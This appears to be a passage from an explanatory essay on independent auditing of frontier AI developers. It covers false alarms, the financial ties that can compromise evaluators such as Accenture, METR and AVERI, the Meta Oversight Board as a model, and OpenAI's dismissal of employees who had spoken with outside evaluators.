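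Wider access will also produce more false alarms. Suppose 100 safety claims include ten false ones, and a careful watchdog detects eight of these but wrongly disputes one in ten of the 90 true claims. Nine of its 17 accusations would be mistaken. Those nine could delay a useful product or lead regulators to ignore the watchdog. Mistaken challenges can do far more harm than this, as the belief that HIV was harmless did.

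The number of false alarms depends heavily on the standard of proof, so the way to reduce them is to check accusations more carefully before acting on them. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors in a draft while keeping a record of its objections. Public evidence protects against false alarms even better because anyone can check it, for example by counting the hot turbines in a photograph.

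### Money and independence

Outside audits need funding, and an auditor that relies on a few large clients for it may lose its independence. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as warnings of this. In financial auditing, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees can be enough to raise doubts. Frontier AI has so few developers that auditors would find it hard to stay below that level. An audit firm that worked only for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and charged them equally would get 11 per cent of its income from each.

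Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has close ties to the company. Anthropic will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Some of these evaluators might compete with Accenture for such work, but financial auditors have long followed similar restrictions.

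Non-profits have funders too. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so losing a company's goodwill would probably hurt it less than it would a smaller group. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes AI auditing but does not plan to conduct audits. Kahn reports that it received money from an insurer that would benefit from audits. Current and former employees of AI companies have also donated. The institute's funders are unlikely to pay for research concluding that audits are a waste of money, though this doesn't make its arguments wrong.

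Evaluators can also become less independent without being paid. One who depends on a company for access may soften criticism to keep that access, and one who works beside the company's staff may come to share their assumptions. ACT UP's members had similar suspicions about colleagues who joined official committees.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts from its social networks, has tried to solve some of these problems. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. One founding member, who is hardly neutral, argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the board has remained independent, but acknowledges that Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it and can ignore its wider recommendations. The board's decisions on individual cases do bind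 Meta, however, and none of the AI evaluators can issue binding decisions.

Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, embedded evaluators could have every document they asked for and still not hear about problems that nobody wrote down.
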